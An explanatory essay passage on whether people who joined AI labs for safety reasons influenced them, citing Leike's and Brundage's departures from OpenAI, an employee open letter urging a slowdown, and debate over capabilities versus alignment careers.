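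Two of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 had helped write 80,000 Hours' early advice. Jan Leike, who wrote its 2016 syllabus, had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and become joint head of a team that was supposed to get a fifth of the company's computing power. He resigned in May 2024, said safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic. OpenAI broke up the team. Miles Brundage, who wrote the 2017 guide to AI policy careers, had worked at OpenAI since 2018 and left that October to do policy work independently.

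Neither Leike nor Brundage had drifted away from safety. Leike's team shows that people inside a lab could secure a large promise, but OpenAI's reported failure to keep it is the best evidence that their influence was limited, at least there. Both men were far better known than most people who follow careers advice, so a junior employee could have expected less influence.

By 2026, concern inside the labs was much more widespread. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, over 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, described the letter more bluntly in its newsletter, as employees asking "for a slowdown". The letter weakens the claim that people who join a lab stop worrying.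 But nobody knows how many of the signatories came through effective altruism, or how many started worrying only when they saw what their systems could do. The signatories also turned to the government, perhaps because they thought no company would slow down enough by itself.

Anthropic slowed down a little in November 2026, when Amodei delayed the pretraining of its next model until January. He is probably the clearest example of someone who joined a lab to work on safety and later changed how a lab behaved. To do so, he first co-founded Anthropic and spent almost six years helping it become one of the leaders in the AI race.

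In the same year, someone asked one of Agrippa's opponents what they thought of the 2022 argument four years on. This person had defended capabilities jobs as one of the best ways to learn, at least until people could learn as well by doing alignment work directly. They now wrote that Agrippa had been "significantly closer to the correct position". This is only one person's view, and they gave no figures on how many people had moved into safety work.

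They also thought they had both been asking the wrong question, and should have asked what they meant by alignment research and capabilities research, and whether the line between the two was clear enough to decide whom to shun. If the work is so similar, they wrote, it is hard to justify calling one extremely good and the other extremely bad. Anyone who tried to count the people who had moved to safety would face the same difficulty. Ziegler, for example, was on OpenAI's safety team from his first day, and people still disagree about whether the method he worked on there made AI safer.
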